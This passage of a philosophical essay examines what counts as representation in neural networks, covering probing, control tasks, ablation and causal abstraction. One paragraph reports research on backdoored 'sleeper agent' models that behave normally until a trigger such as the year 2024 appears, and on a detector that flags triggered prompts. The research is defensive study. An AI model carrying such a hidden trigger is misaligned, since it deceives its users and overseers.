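A state may satisfy one of these and not another. *Contextual realism about neural representation* (2023) argues that Cao's pragmatism is a form of realism that depends on context, although it sounds close to Egan's view. That classification seems right, because a researcher chooses the question and the probe but does not decide whether the intervention works.

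The philosopher Dimitri Coelho Mollo calls his position *deflationary realism*. He starts from public representations, such as maps and signs, which people make and consult in order to act. In his view, cognitive scientists take the model used to explain these objects and apply it to brains. He thinks this is justified because the model is used to explain the same thing in both cases, but the model idealises the brain and so matches it only partly. For example, nothing in the brain reads a map as a hiker does. The view is realist because the match depends on what is in the system, and deflationary because it does not treat representation as a further, special property of the state.

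Coelho Mollo's view would exclude states that the model fits badly, such as a constant that nothing in the system uses as information. But idealised models fit more or less well, so the view suggests that representations differ from other states only by degree. That may be true, but it gives a researcher less to test than Cao's view does. To decide whether *h*₁ is enough like a map, the researcher would have to specify which features of maps matter.

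### Shea's task functions

Nicholas Shea gives the most demanding account in this family in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). It requires the system to have a *task function*, which is an outcome that the system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances, and that it produces because a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised it.

Shea gives the example of a squirrel that raids a bird feeder, reaching it from many starting points and past many obstacles. If we explained each trip by listing nerve signals and muscle movements, every trip would have a different explanation. We can explain all the trips in the same way by saying that the squirrel represents its goal and the space around it.

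The internal states must also stand in an *exploitable relation* to the world, which can be a correlation, as between smoke and fire, or a structural correspondence, as between a map and a city. A state usually has many relations of both kinds, and on Shea's theory its content comes from the one that explains how the system performs its task function. In the four example sentences, *h*₁ correlates equally well with plural subjects and with nouns ending in "s". If learning stabilised correct answers about grammatical number, the correlation with plural subjects is the one that explains the network's success.

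Shea's theory excludes inert information, as Level 3 does. It also excludes states in systems with the wrong history. Suppose that a random process produced the weights of the three-unit network, and that nothing had yet favoured its answers. The network would behave exactly like a trained copy, but it would have no task function and so no representations yet. No experiment on the activations could reveal the difference. This seldom matters in practice, because researchers know that training shaped the networks they study, though they may still disagree about which outcome the training stabilised. Because it requires a certain history, the theory is hardly minimal, and it certainly isn't deflationary in Egan's sense.

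Cameron Yetman's *Representation in large language models* argues that Shea ties representation too closely to success. Someone who consistently holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will robustly get lost, but they are still using a map. Yetman therefore requires only that a representation enable robust behaviour, whether or not that behaviour succeeds. But the map already has its content because its makers drew it for people who would hold it properly, and an internal state has no such makers. If a system's use of a state had always led to failure, it is hard to see why that state would represent Toronto rather than nothing.

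### Plants and the charge of liberality

Morgan and Piccinini point out that a plant's internal clock matches the cycle of day and night, that light signals synchronise it with that cycle, and that the plant uses it to turn its leaves towards the sun. The clock therefore meets all of Gallistel's conditions. It would probably meet Shea's too, since natural selection presumably stabilised the outcome. The critic says that if plants have representations, functional accounts are too liberal, however many conditions they impose.

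Morgan and Piccinini instead accept the broad notion as legitimate and reject the assumption that representation is always mental. They note that biologists explained life by identifying what is distinctive about living things and finding the mechanisms behind it, not by stretching the word "alive" to cover rocks. A science of the mind should likewise look for the particular kinds of representation that minds have. For instance, minds can think about things that don't exist, but a plant's internal clock can't. A neuron whose function was to track centaurs could never perform that function, so a thought about centaurs needs another explanation. Morgan and Piccinini suggest that the brain combines a representation of a man's upper body with one of a horse's.

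*Representation Re-construed* instead tries to narrow the notion by keeping receptors but adding that people ascribe natural representations only to systems they construe as organisms. This would explain why scientists reject the absurd cases. The proposal can't exclude plants, which are organisms. It is also of little use for a neural network, because whether people construe the network as an organism settles this background condition for all its states at once.

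Richmond, in *What is a theory of neural representation for?*, sees no need for a narrower definition. He observes that neuroscience journals contain plenty about representations but almost nothing about whether a definition lets in things that arguably don't represent. He suggests that philosophers ask what the word "representation" does for science instead of what property it picks out. He answers that it helps scientists project the structure of one domain onto another. For example, the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of the heavens, contains a pin that slides in a slot. Whether or not this part really represents an irregularity in the moon's motion, researchers understand it by treating it as if it does, which helps them work out what relations to look for among the gears.

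Cao takes a similar view on a podcast from The Transmitter (2025). She says neuroscientists can keep using "representation" for things that have little to do with mental representation, and that the only harm comes from confusing the two and "pretending like we have an explanation when we don't". Edouard Machery, another philosopher on the programme, replied that neuroscientists do distinguish the two uses. Baker and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since they find that people often read a study that shows only a correlation as implying that the brain uses the information.

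The reply that breadth is harmless succeeds against the plant objection, because the plant case shows only that a Level 3 criterion applies to many systems. Sorting the states of a single network would be a problem only if the criterion also applied to most of the states within each system. The thickness of a tree's trunk carries information about the tree's age, but so far as anyone knows the tree doesn't use the thickness to keep track of its age, so the criterion can accept the plant's clock and exclude the trunk's thickness. The plant objection does block the further step from finding that a network represents something to concluding that it has a mind.

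### Representation and memorised look-up

Yetman uses the *look-up table*, a stored list that pairs each input with an output, as a clear case of a network that succeeds at a task without representing anything relevant to it. A system that uses such a table retrieves its answers instead of working them out. A child who has only memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 can't say what 13 × 12 is. Some critics of language models describe them in terms that suggest enormous look-up tables.

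Against look-up, Yetman sets processing that depends on representations in his own sense. He gives four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent a feature:

- The state carries information about the feature.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature.
- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

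A look-up table should fail on inputs it doesn't contain, so researchers can test for one by presenting new inputs. Yetman describes an experiment by Li and colleagues (2023), who trained a small language model on millions of records of the board game Othello. The records listed only moves, with no information about the board or the rules. The model made legal moves 99.99 per cent of the time. The researchers then retrained it on records that left out a quarter of the possible games and tested it on the full range. It still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time, although it could not have memorised the missing games.

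Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a language model sixty examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when they scrambled the pairs at random. The model might have seen the correct pairs in its training data, so they also "rotated" the colours, which made every pair wrong but preserved the relations among the colours. The model did equally well, at 36 per cent. Its accuracy was still low, but memorised pairs would not explain this result.

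These results are strong evidence against exact look-up, at least in the cases tested, but weaker evidence for representations. Yetman argues partly by elimination, claiming that there is no other serious alternative, but one of his own examples includes two. Maha has to collect her children from school by a route she has never driven. If she arrives, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road or followed a habit of turning right that happens to work in her town. Yetman accepts this and concludes that behaviour alone can never establish that a system uses representations, so researchers have to look inside it.

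It is also unclear what counts as look-up. Some writers suggest that language models retrieve answers approximately, by grouping similar inputs together. A translator that had never encountered the word "kitty" could produce the French word *chaton* because "kitty" shares pairs of letters with "kitten". Yetman replies that the groups are themselves representations of features of the input, so approximate look-up is a kind of representation-based processing. If so, only exact retrieval counts as look-up rather than representation-based processing.

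Even exact retrieval involves internal states that register which input has arrived and cause the matching output. Those states carry information that the system exploits. Robustness is nearly the only condition that separates them from representations, and Yetman grants that robustness depends on the task and the setting. The language model BERT, for example, tended to judge that one sentence followed from another whenever the second contained all the words of the first. This shortcut works on many test sets but fails on those that researchers built to expose it. According to Yetman, whether BERT's behaviour counts as robust depends on whether we want to explain its scores on the ordinary tests or assess its understanding of language.

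Functional accounts still have a definite case to exclude in look-up, and language models do sometimes recite memorised text. But the distinction between look-up and computation primarily concerns how a network produces an answer. The same network may retrieve one answer and work out the next, so whether one of its states counts as a representation may depend on the input.

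## The information test: what can be read from a state

Functional accounts disagree about history, biology and success, but they overlap enough for Harding to pick out three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept in some form. Harding's project is to turn each condition into a test on a language model. A pattern of activations *h(D)* represents a property *Z* of the inputs if:

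- *h(D)* carries information about *Z*
- the system uses that information to perform task *D*
- an activation vector *h(s)* could, at least in principle, misrepresent *Z* for some input *s*

Harding presents these as "building blocks" that different theories can combine in different ways, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. Engineers could still treat them as roughly necessary and sufficient in many experiments. They fit Shea's theory fairly well, for example. Carrying information supplies the correlation that Shea requires, and showing that the system uses that information is a first step towards explaining how the system performs its task function.

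The tests are idealised, since no experiment could try every probe or control for every other property. Harding therefore treats support for a representational claim as a matter of degree, with the amount required depending on our explanatory interests. Harding also stipulates the task *D*, without asking which task a language model "really" performs, so any verdict is relative to *D*.

The information condition is the easiest of the three to test. On its own it amounts to Level 1 in Baker and colleagues' scheme.

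### How a probe measures information

To test a layer for information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, a researcher runs labelled sentences through the network and records the layer's activation vector for each one. Keeping the network's weights fixed, the researcher then trains a probe on some of these vectors to assign a probability to each label, and tests it on vectors from held-out sentences. A *linear* probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label and converts the sums into probabilities. A *multilayer* probe is a small neural network with hidden units.

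The usual score is the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 bits, 1/2 gives 1 bit, and 1/4 gives 2 bits. Harding calls a probe successful if its average loss on the held-back sentences is below some threshold.

This loss is connected to *mutual information*, the standard measure of how far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The entropy *H(Z)* is our uncertainty about the label before we see the activations, and the conditional entropy *H(Z | h)* is the average uncertainty left once we have seen them. Mutual information is the difference:

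*I(Z; h)* = *H(Z)* − *H(Z | h)*

Nobody can calculate *H(Z | h)* directly for a large network, because that would require the true probability of each label given every possible activation vector. A probe only estimates those probabilities. If its estimates were perfect, its expected loss would equal *H(Z | h)*. Any inaccuracy adds a penalty, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. So the expected loss is at least *H(Z | h)*, and

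*I(Z; h)* ≥ *H(Z)* − expected loss

A bad probe can miss information that the activations carry, but no probe can predict a property more accurately over all inputs than that information allows. A probe might exceed this limit by luck on a small test set. Harding therefore proposes that the activations *h(D)* bear information about a property *Z* if and only if we can find a probe that successfully predicts *Z* from them.

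The inequality supports only half of that proposal, because a low loss establishes that the information is there, but a high loss does not establish that it is absent. The probe may have been too simple or had too little training, so Barez and colleagues list "not encoded" among the conclusions researchers should not draw from low probe accuracy.

### The test on three units

In the three-unit network, the subject's number, *a*, and the topic, *b*, are independent coin tosses, so each has an entropy of 1 bit.

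| Unit | Information about number (*a*) | Information about topic (*b*) | Weight in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | 1 bit | 0 bits | 2 |
| *h*₂ | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| *h*₃ | 0 bits | 0 bits | −1 |

Knowing *h*₁ leaves no uncertainty about *a*, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Suppose a half-trained probe reads *h*₁ and always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9. Its loss is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, so *h*₁ carries at least 0.85 bits about the number of the subject. A probe that reads *h*₃ receives the same value for every sentence, so the best it can do is give each label a probability of 0.5. Its lowest possible loss is 1 bit, which gives a lower bound of zero.

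These amounts belong to the units' values across all four sentences, since on any single sentence every unit is a constant.

The information test therefore excludes the constant unit, which the network needs, and accepts *h*₂, which the network never uses.

Large systems contain similar cases. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. The paper also cites work showing that language models encode linguistic properties their training task does not require.

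For some purposes, it is enough that a state contains the information. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as the year 2024, appeared in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a detector without using the trigger or any examples of the bad behaviour. They took the model's average activations when the answer to a question like "Are you doing something dangerous?" was "yes", and subtracted the average when it was "no". This gave them a direction in activation space, and they scored new prompts by how far the activations lay along it. The score had an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered prompt would almost always score higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one.

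MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the model's triggered and untriggered activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Separating them is enough for a safety filter, but it doesn't show that the model represents its own behaviour as dangerous.

### Why almost everything passes

The problem extends beyond the occasional unused unit. Suppose that a layer is a lossless encoding, so that someone could reconstruct the sentence from its activations. Then *H(Z | h)* is zero for every property Z that the sentence determines, and the layer carries the maximum information about all of them, as does the sentence itself before any network has processed it. Harding notes that the activations of language models are relatively lossless, so real models come close to this case.

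We can see the effect in the small network with a made-up property. Call a sentence *mixed* if it has a plural subject or is about food, but not both. "The keys are lost" and "The soup is cold" are mixed, and the other two examples are not. Neither *h*₁ nor *h*₂ alone carries any information about whether a sentence is mixed, but together they carry 1 bit, because we can calculate the answer from both values as *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 2·*h*₁·*h*₂.

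A linear probe cannot do this calculation. It does best by assigning each answer a probability of 50% every time, which gives a loss of 1 bit. With a multilayer probe, the calculation can be done perfectly. By the definition of mutual information, the layer carried information about the property all along, yet only the probe computes the property, and nothing in the network responds to it.

### Control tasks

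In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They trained probes on the internal states of ELMo, a 2018 language model, to identify each word's part of speech from 45 tags. High accuracy might reflect grammatical information that ELMo had computed, or the probe might have recognised each word and memorised its usual tag.

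For comparison they made up a *control task*, in which they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. No grammatical pattern connects the tags, so a probe can learn them only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
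|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The accuracies on the real task are almost identical, but the large multilayer probe learned the meaningless tags nearly as well as the real ones. Testing on new sentences had not exposed this because most of the words in them had appeared in training. Harding rightly argues that success on unseen inputs shows that a correlation is not a coincidence, but a probe can succeed on unseen sentences by memorising words.

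The large probe often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the large probe picked up separate signs that the word was plural and that it was part of a name, and combined them itself.

Critics soon questioned the comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one tag in a control task, so the ideal way to solve a control task is pure memorisation, and the task bears little resemblance to language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its own probe reached 74.48 per cent on a control task, which would make it the least selective of the probes tested, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. It traces the problem to Hewitt and Liang's assumption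 that a network's activations could not encode random tags.

That assumption is false if "encode" means "carry information about". The random tag is a function of the word, so a layer that preserves the word's identity carries complete information about the tag. Measured by mutual information, real parts of speech are no better encoded than random tags. Control tasks are still useful because they measure whether the probe can find a regular pattern or has to learn the answers word by word.

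### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network is a natural test for any criterion, since its weights are random and it can't have learned to represent anything. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through layers with random weights. (The word vectors themselves came from the trained model, so only the processing of context was random.)

A multilayer probe identified parts of speech with 97.1 per cent accuracy from the random network and 97.0 per cent from ELMo's trained second layer. Selectivity was 1.6 for the random network and 8.8 for the second layer. On the harder task of identifying the word on which each word grammatically depends, accuracy differed too. The simplest probe scored 79.9 per cent on the random network and 84.5 per cent on the second layer. Hewitt and Liang also report that Zhang and Bowman (2018) found almost equal part-of-speech accuracy for trained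 and untrained networks until they gave the probes much less training data. Accuracy was then higher for the trained networks.

The same difficulty arises with newer interpretability methods. Researchers now often use *sparse autoencoders*, which learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of components called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope that each latent will correspond to one intelligible feature. Because there may be tens of thousands of latents, researchers have a language model describe each one from the passages that activate it most. They then check whether a model can use that description to identify where the latent is active.

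Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies whose trained weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In many settings the descriptions scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers kept the trained weights but replaced each word with fresh random noise every time it occurred.

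A high score seems to require that a word affect the activations consistently, which can happen even in a random network. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers preserve the sparse structure already present in language and may even sharpen it. They use toy models to show that both preservation and sharpening are possible, but do not determine which explains their results.

Training did have an effect that the scores didn't reflect. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features, while latents in the random copies continued to respond to only one or a few words. Heap and colleagues conclude that an average description score can't establish that sparse autoencoders find something real in trained models, and that researchers should routinely compare their results with those from a random network. They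 do not claim that the autoencoders find nothing real.

The random networks are true positives for the information condition. A latent that is active whenever "the" appears carries information about that word, however the weights were set. The condition is weak enough to include this latent, but Shea's requirement of a history of learning or selection would exclude it.

### What chance alone would produce

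Some of the apparent information may not exist, because a researcher who searches a wide layer with few examples will almost always find a "number unit" by chance. If a layer has 100 units whose outputs are independent coin tosses regardless of the input, each unit has a 1/16 probability of matching the number of the subject in all four example sentences. The probability that at least one unit does so is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or 99.8 per cent. With 20 sentences, it falls to about one in ten thousand.

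A statistical null test guards against this by estimating the score that chance would produce, often by shuffling the labels and repeating the analysis. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will restore the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position and trained control probes on the result. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

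This control rules out the explanation that the probes read only position. Some other property that varies among states at the same position might still explain their success, since a null test rules out only the alternatives the researcher thought of.

Chance can also inflate comparisons between networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues measured whether different models organise their inputs alike. For each pair of inputs, they compared how similar the activations were in one model with how similar they were in the other. The scores rose as models became larger and more capable, even between models of text and models of images. They proposed that the models were converging because they all approximate one underlying reality.

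Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenged the measurements of similarity between models. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) explain the group's proof that opportunities for spurious correlation grow with model size, so larger models may look more alike by accident. Testing the models on new sentences would not fix this, because new sentences would bring new coincidences. Researchers have to estimate how much similarity to expect by chance and correct for it. After Gröger and colleagues did so, many of the reported effects disappeared, but a more modest, local kind of similarity remained.

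Landau and Keren take the result to show that a philosophical worry about mere correlation has practical consequences. They are right, but the correction removes only correlations due to chance. The similarity that survived is evidence that models organise some information in the same way. Correcting for chance cannot show whether they use that information or what it is about. Similarly, *h*₂ correlates perfectly with the topic and would pass any null test, but passing would not show whether the network uses *h*₂ or what *h*₂ is about.

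### Whether a simpler probe draws a better line

A powerful probe can extract almost anything, so the obvious remedy is to allow only weak ones. Restricting probes to linear ones gives the right result for the *mixed* property, which the layer "carries" only if the probe is powerful enough to compute it. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes partly for this reason. They also cite Sutter and colleagues (2025), who showed that a sufficiently complex mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to any causal model.

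However, researchers have to choose the limit, and their choice affects the results. On the task of finding grammatical dependencies, Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe of ELMo's first layer scored 89.0 per cent and their largest scored 93.9. They infer that the activations contain some information about sentence structure in a form that the simpler probe cannot extract. Under a strict limit, that information would not count. The ranking of layers also depends on the measure used. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), so there is no neutral answer to which layer "better represents" parts of speech.

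One response is to use a graded measure instead of a cut-off. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how compactly the correct labels can be transmitted to someone who already has the activations. The message can consist of a description of a probe and corrections for its mistakes. This penalises complexity, because a probe that memorises thousands of random tags needs a longer description than one that exploits a simple regularity. The paper argues that this measure avoids the tuning that selectivity requires. It also replaces a yes-or-no question with one about how easily a property can be extracted. That may be the better question, but researchers would still have to choose a threshold to separate representations from other states.

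A more principled way to choose the limit is to look at the rest of the network. Harding distinguishes two uses of probes. Researchers can use them to locate layers worth investigating, and any convenient limit will do for that. They can also use a probe as a *proxy* for the downstream system, a stand-in for the way the network itself might decode the information. In that case the limit should reflect what the downstream system can do. The three-unit network computes a single weighted sum, which is a good reason to allow only linear probes.

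In a real language model, many non-linear layers may follow the one under study. Harding cites evidence that such models still often decode information linearly, but treats the linear limit as open to revision and the full list of suitable proxies as an open problem. The ban on memorisation is also uncertain. Harding interprets control tasks as assuming that the downstream system could not be using memorised associations. That assumption is plausible for grammar, but much of what a language model has to learn, such as each country's capital, follows no rule and has to be memorised case by case.

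Limiting the probe therefore improves the information test, provided that the limit comes from the network. The test then shows whether this network could read the information, not just whether the information is present, which is the step from Level 1 to Level 2. But the limit can't exclude *h*₂. A probe with a single weight can read the topic from that unit, and any limit that stopped it would also stop a probe from reading the subject's number from *h*₁. To tell the two units apart, someone has to change their values and observe the answer.

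## The use test: whether the network relies on the information

Harding's second condition is that the system uses the information a pattern of activations carries about a property *Z*. Most changes to the activations reveal little about whether it does. Overwriting half a layer with noise, for example, will make the output worse whatever the layer represented. Suppose instead that we could remove the information about *Z* from an activation vector, in whatever form the downstream system reads it, and leave the rest of the vector alone. If the output gets worse, the system was using that information. It is hard to define what counts as removing the information and what counts as the rest of the vector.

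### Removing information from one state

Mutual information is defined for a whole pattern of activations, so Harding measures a single vector's information relative to a probe. The measure is the entropy *H(g(h(s)))* of the probabilities that the probe *g* assigns to the labels of *Z* given the vector *h(s)*. If the labels are "singular" and "plural" and the probe assigns 0.99 to "plural", the entropy is about 0.08 bits. If it assigns 0.5 to each label, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two labels. The measure doesn't depend on whether the probe favours the right label.

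Researchers know every weight in the downstream system, but the weights don't tell them how it decodes a property such as grammatical number. The downstream system need not contain any step that announces "plural" before the rest of the computation. Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for it. Two constraints narrow the choice:

- **Linearity:** only linear probes qualify.
- **Size:** no smaller probe of the same type does at least as well.

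An intervention *a* turns an activation vector into an altered one. It meets the *ablate condition* for *Z* if, for every successful stand-in *g*,

*H(g(a(h(s))))* > *H(g(h(s)))*

The word "every" matters because the downstream system may decode the property in a way that a given probe misses. The information would then remain after the intervention, and the unchanged output would wrongly suggest that the network did not use it.

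The *control condition* also requires the intervention to leave the other information in the vector intact. For every other property, the successful stand-ins must give nearly the same probabilities before and after the intervention. Harding imagines BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us", where it gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Suppose researchers remove the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT then gives the two verbs equal probabilities. BERT may have been using grammatical number, but the same result could occur if the intervention also scrambled the information about which words depend on which.

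The output must also get worse *in an expected way*. One of Harding's referees gave the example of a model that continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. Removing the information about whether the subject is singular or plural should bring both close to 50 per cent. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent of the time and "were" 1 per cent, it still distinguishes singular from plural, so its worse score is no evidence that it had been using that information.

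### What the condition leaves open

Which probes count as plausible stand-ins remains an open problem. Harding advises researchers to train several, treat them as a sample, and control for the properties used in rival explanations. Researchers must also decide how much disturbance to those properties to tolerate. Harding suggests comparing this disturbance with that caused by random changes of the same size.

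The test also does not specify how much worse the output must get. A small drop in performance may be weak evidence of use, but a large drop can mislead too, because the intervention may push activations so far from their usual values that the network behaves strangely for unrelated reasons. A network may also have back-up mechanisms that hide the loss of information it normally uses. Both problems are worse when many layers lie between the altered state and the output.

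Correlated properties are a deeper problem. In the four sentences given to the three-unit network, the plural subjects are the nouns that end in "s", so no intervention could remove one property and preserve the other. A sentence with the subject "children" would separate them, because "children" is plural but doesn't end in "s". But if two properties always occur together in the training data, Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which of them the state represents.

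### Deleting and exchanging the three units

The three-unit network answers "plural" when 2·*h*₁ + 0·*h*₂ − *h*₃ is at least 0. The crudest intervention sets a unit to 0 for every sentence. With *h*₁ at 0, the network always answers "singular", and with *h*₃ at 0 it always answers "plural", so in either case it is right half the time. Setting *h*₂ to 0 makes no difference.

Deletion therefore accepts the constant unit, while the information test accepts *h*₂. Only *h*₁ passes both.

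Setting *h*₁ to 0 doesn't remove information in Harding's sense. A good probe would give "singular" a high probability for every sentence, so its entropy would not rise. Setting *h*₁ to ½ works better, because a probe that is equally accurate for singular and plural subjects would then give each label 50 per cent. The score becomes 2·½ − 1 = 0, exactly on the boundary. The network treats a tie as plural, so it answers "plural" every time, and its accuracy is again 50 per cent.

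Any intervention on *h*₃ alone trivially meets the ablate condition. The condition requires the entropy of successful probes to rise, but no probe can predict the subject's number from this unit. Harding avoids this result by first establishing that the information is there and only then asking whether the system uses it.

An *interchange intervention* replaces a state with the value it takes on another input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Atticus Geiger, Harding and Thomas Icard, notes that researchers also call this "activation patching". If we run the network on "The key is lost" but give *h*₁ its value from "The keys are lost", the answer changes from "singular" to "plural". Exchanging *h*₂ can change that unit's value but never the answer. Exchanging *h*₃ changes nothing, because its value is always 1.

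| Unit | Information about some property | Accuracy with the unit set to 0 | Answers changed by exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | 1 bit (number) | 50% | 8 of 16 |
| *h*₂ | 1 bit (topic) | 100% | 0 of 16 |
| *h*₃ | 0 bits | 50% | 0 of 16 |

The last column covers every pairing of a sentence with a donor sentence, including pairings of a sentence with itself. Interchange excludes the constant unit without a separate information test, because a state that never varies has the same value for every donor sentence. It also shows whether the answer changes in the direction that the proposed content predicts, as Cao's pragmatic view requires.

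Harding has two reservations about this method. An exchange isolates a property only if the two inputs differ in no other relevant way, and such pairs are hard to construct outside simple grammatical examples. The method also assumes that the donor state carries correct information about the property. If the network had misclassified a plural subject in the donor sentence as singular, copying that state would not show how the network behaves when it has correct information about a plural subject.

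### Erasing a property from a language model

Real models usually spread information about a property over many units, so there is rarely a single unit to delete. Elazar and colleagues called their solution *amnesic probing*. As Harding describes the procedure, researchers train a linear probe to predict a property, then remove from the activations every direction the probe relies on. They repeat this with new probes trained on what remains until no linear probe succeeds. They then run the rest of the model on the reduced activations and check whether its output gets worse. As a baseline, Elazar and colleagues projected the activations onto a random subspace of the same dimension.

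The baseline matters because removing many directions would probably harm any model somewhat. The procedure only approximates Harding's ideal intervention. Its developers found that a non-linear probe could still recover the property afterwards, so it may leave behind information that a non-linear downstream system could use. It can also remove too much, because erasing one property damages any other that shares some of its directions, and some sharing is inevitable once there are more properties than dimensions. Harding still regards the results as useful, though coarse, evidence of use.

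Researchers have also replaced the information along a chosen direction instead of erasing it. They copy only the part of a donor activation that lies along that direction and leave the rest of the original activation unchanged. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues warned that this could produce an "interpretability illusion", and Wu and colleagues published a reply.

The three-unit network shows how such a patch can mislead. The states for "The keys are lost" and "The apples are ripe" are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), which differ only in the topic unit, *h*₂. Copying the part of that difference that lies along the diagonal direction, in which *h*₂ and *h*₃ rise together, adds ½ to both units. The score for "The keys are lost" then falls from 1 to ½, although exchanging either unit alone would have no effect.

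The patch uses a difference in topic, which the network ignores, to push the constant unit to a value it never normally takes. If the weight on *h*₃ were −1.5 instead of −1, the network would still answer every sentence correctly without the patch, but the patch would change the answer from "plural" to "singular". A researcher who saw only that result might conclude that the network uses the topic to judge number. Checking the two units separately would expose the mistake here, but this is harder in a large model, where nobody knows in advance which components to separate.

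### Matching a network to an algorithm

The interventions so far test one state at a time. *Causal abstraction* extends the idea to a whole algorithm. A researcher proposes an algorithm with a few variables and pairs each variable with part of the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if corresponding changes to the two always have corresponding results. Geiger, Harding and Icard write this as

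*τ*(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function *ω* gives the matching intervention on the algorithm, and *τ* translates the network's state into values of the algorithm's variables.

Their main example comes from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or both are mismatched. For example, two diamonds followed by two smiling faces should get a "yes". A natural algorithm has a variable *B*₁ for whether the first pair matches and a variable *B*₂ for whether the second does, and answers "yes" if the two variables are equal.

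To test this algorithm, a researcher might run the network on two matched pairs, then replace the part aligned with *B*₂ with its value from an input whose second pair is mismatched. The algorithm now gives "no", so the network should too. The proportion of such tests on which the two agree is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*.

In 2024, Geiger and other colleagues applied this test to a trained network. They could not find sets of units that played the roles of *B*₁ and *B*₂, but when they rotated the activation space, they found directions that did. A rotation describes the same activations along new axes, as one might measure a position's distance to the north-east instead of to the north, and leaves the network unchanged. Their search method, *distributed alignment search*, learns a suitable rotation by trial and correction.

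Allowing rotations is sensible because trained networks don't necessarily store each variable in its own unit. But the definition of causal abstraction gives no reason to stop at rotations, since any reversible map also describes the same activations in new terms.

### When every algorithm fits

An absurd algorithm illustrates the danger in the three-unit network. As before, a sentence is *mixed* if it has a plural subject or is about food, but not both. Let *M* be 1 if the sentence is mixed and *T* be 1 if it is about food. The algorithm answers "plural" if exactly one of *M* and *T* is 1. This gives the right answer for every sentence, but it relies on the topic, which the network does not use.

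A reversible map can nevertheless match them perfectly. Each pair of values for *h*₁ and *h*₂ corresponds to exactly one pair for *M* and *T*, so either pair can describe the network's states. For "The key is lost", *M* and *T* are both 0. Suppose we set *T* to 1, its value on "The soup is cold", and leave *M* at 0. The only state with those values is *h*₁ = 1 and *h*₂ = 1, so the network outputs "plural". The algorithm also outputs "plural", because exactly one of its variables is 1.

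The same agreement holds for every exchange of either variable, so the interchange-intervention accuracy is 100 per cent. The map changes *h*₁ whenever we change *T*, because otherwise *M* would not stay fixed, and this makes it seem that changing the topic changes the answer. No rotation could produce this agreement, since no weighted sum of the units separates mixed sentences from the rest.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. If a researcher may use any reversible map in each layer, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

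- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

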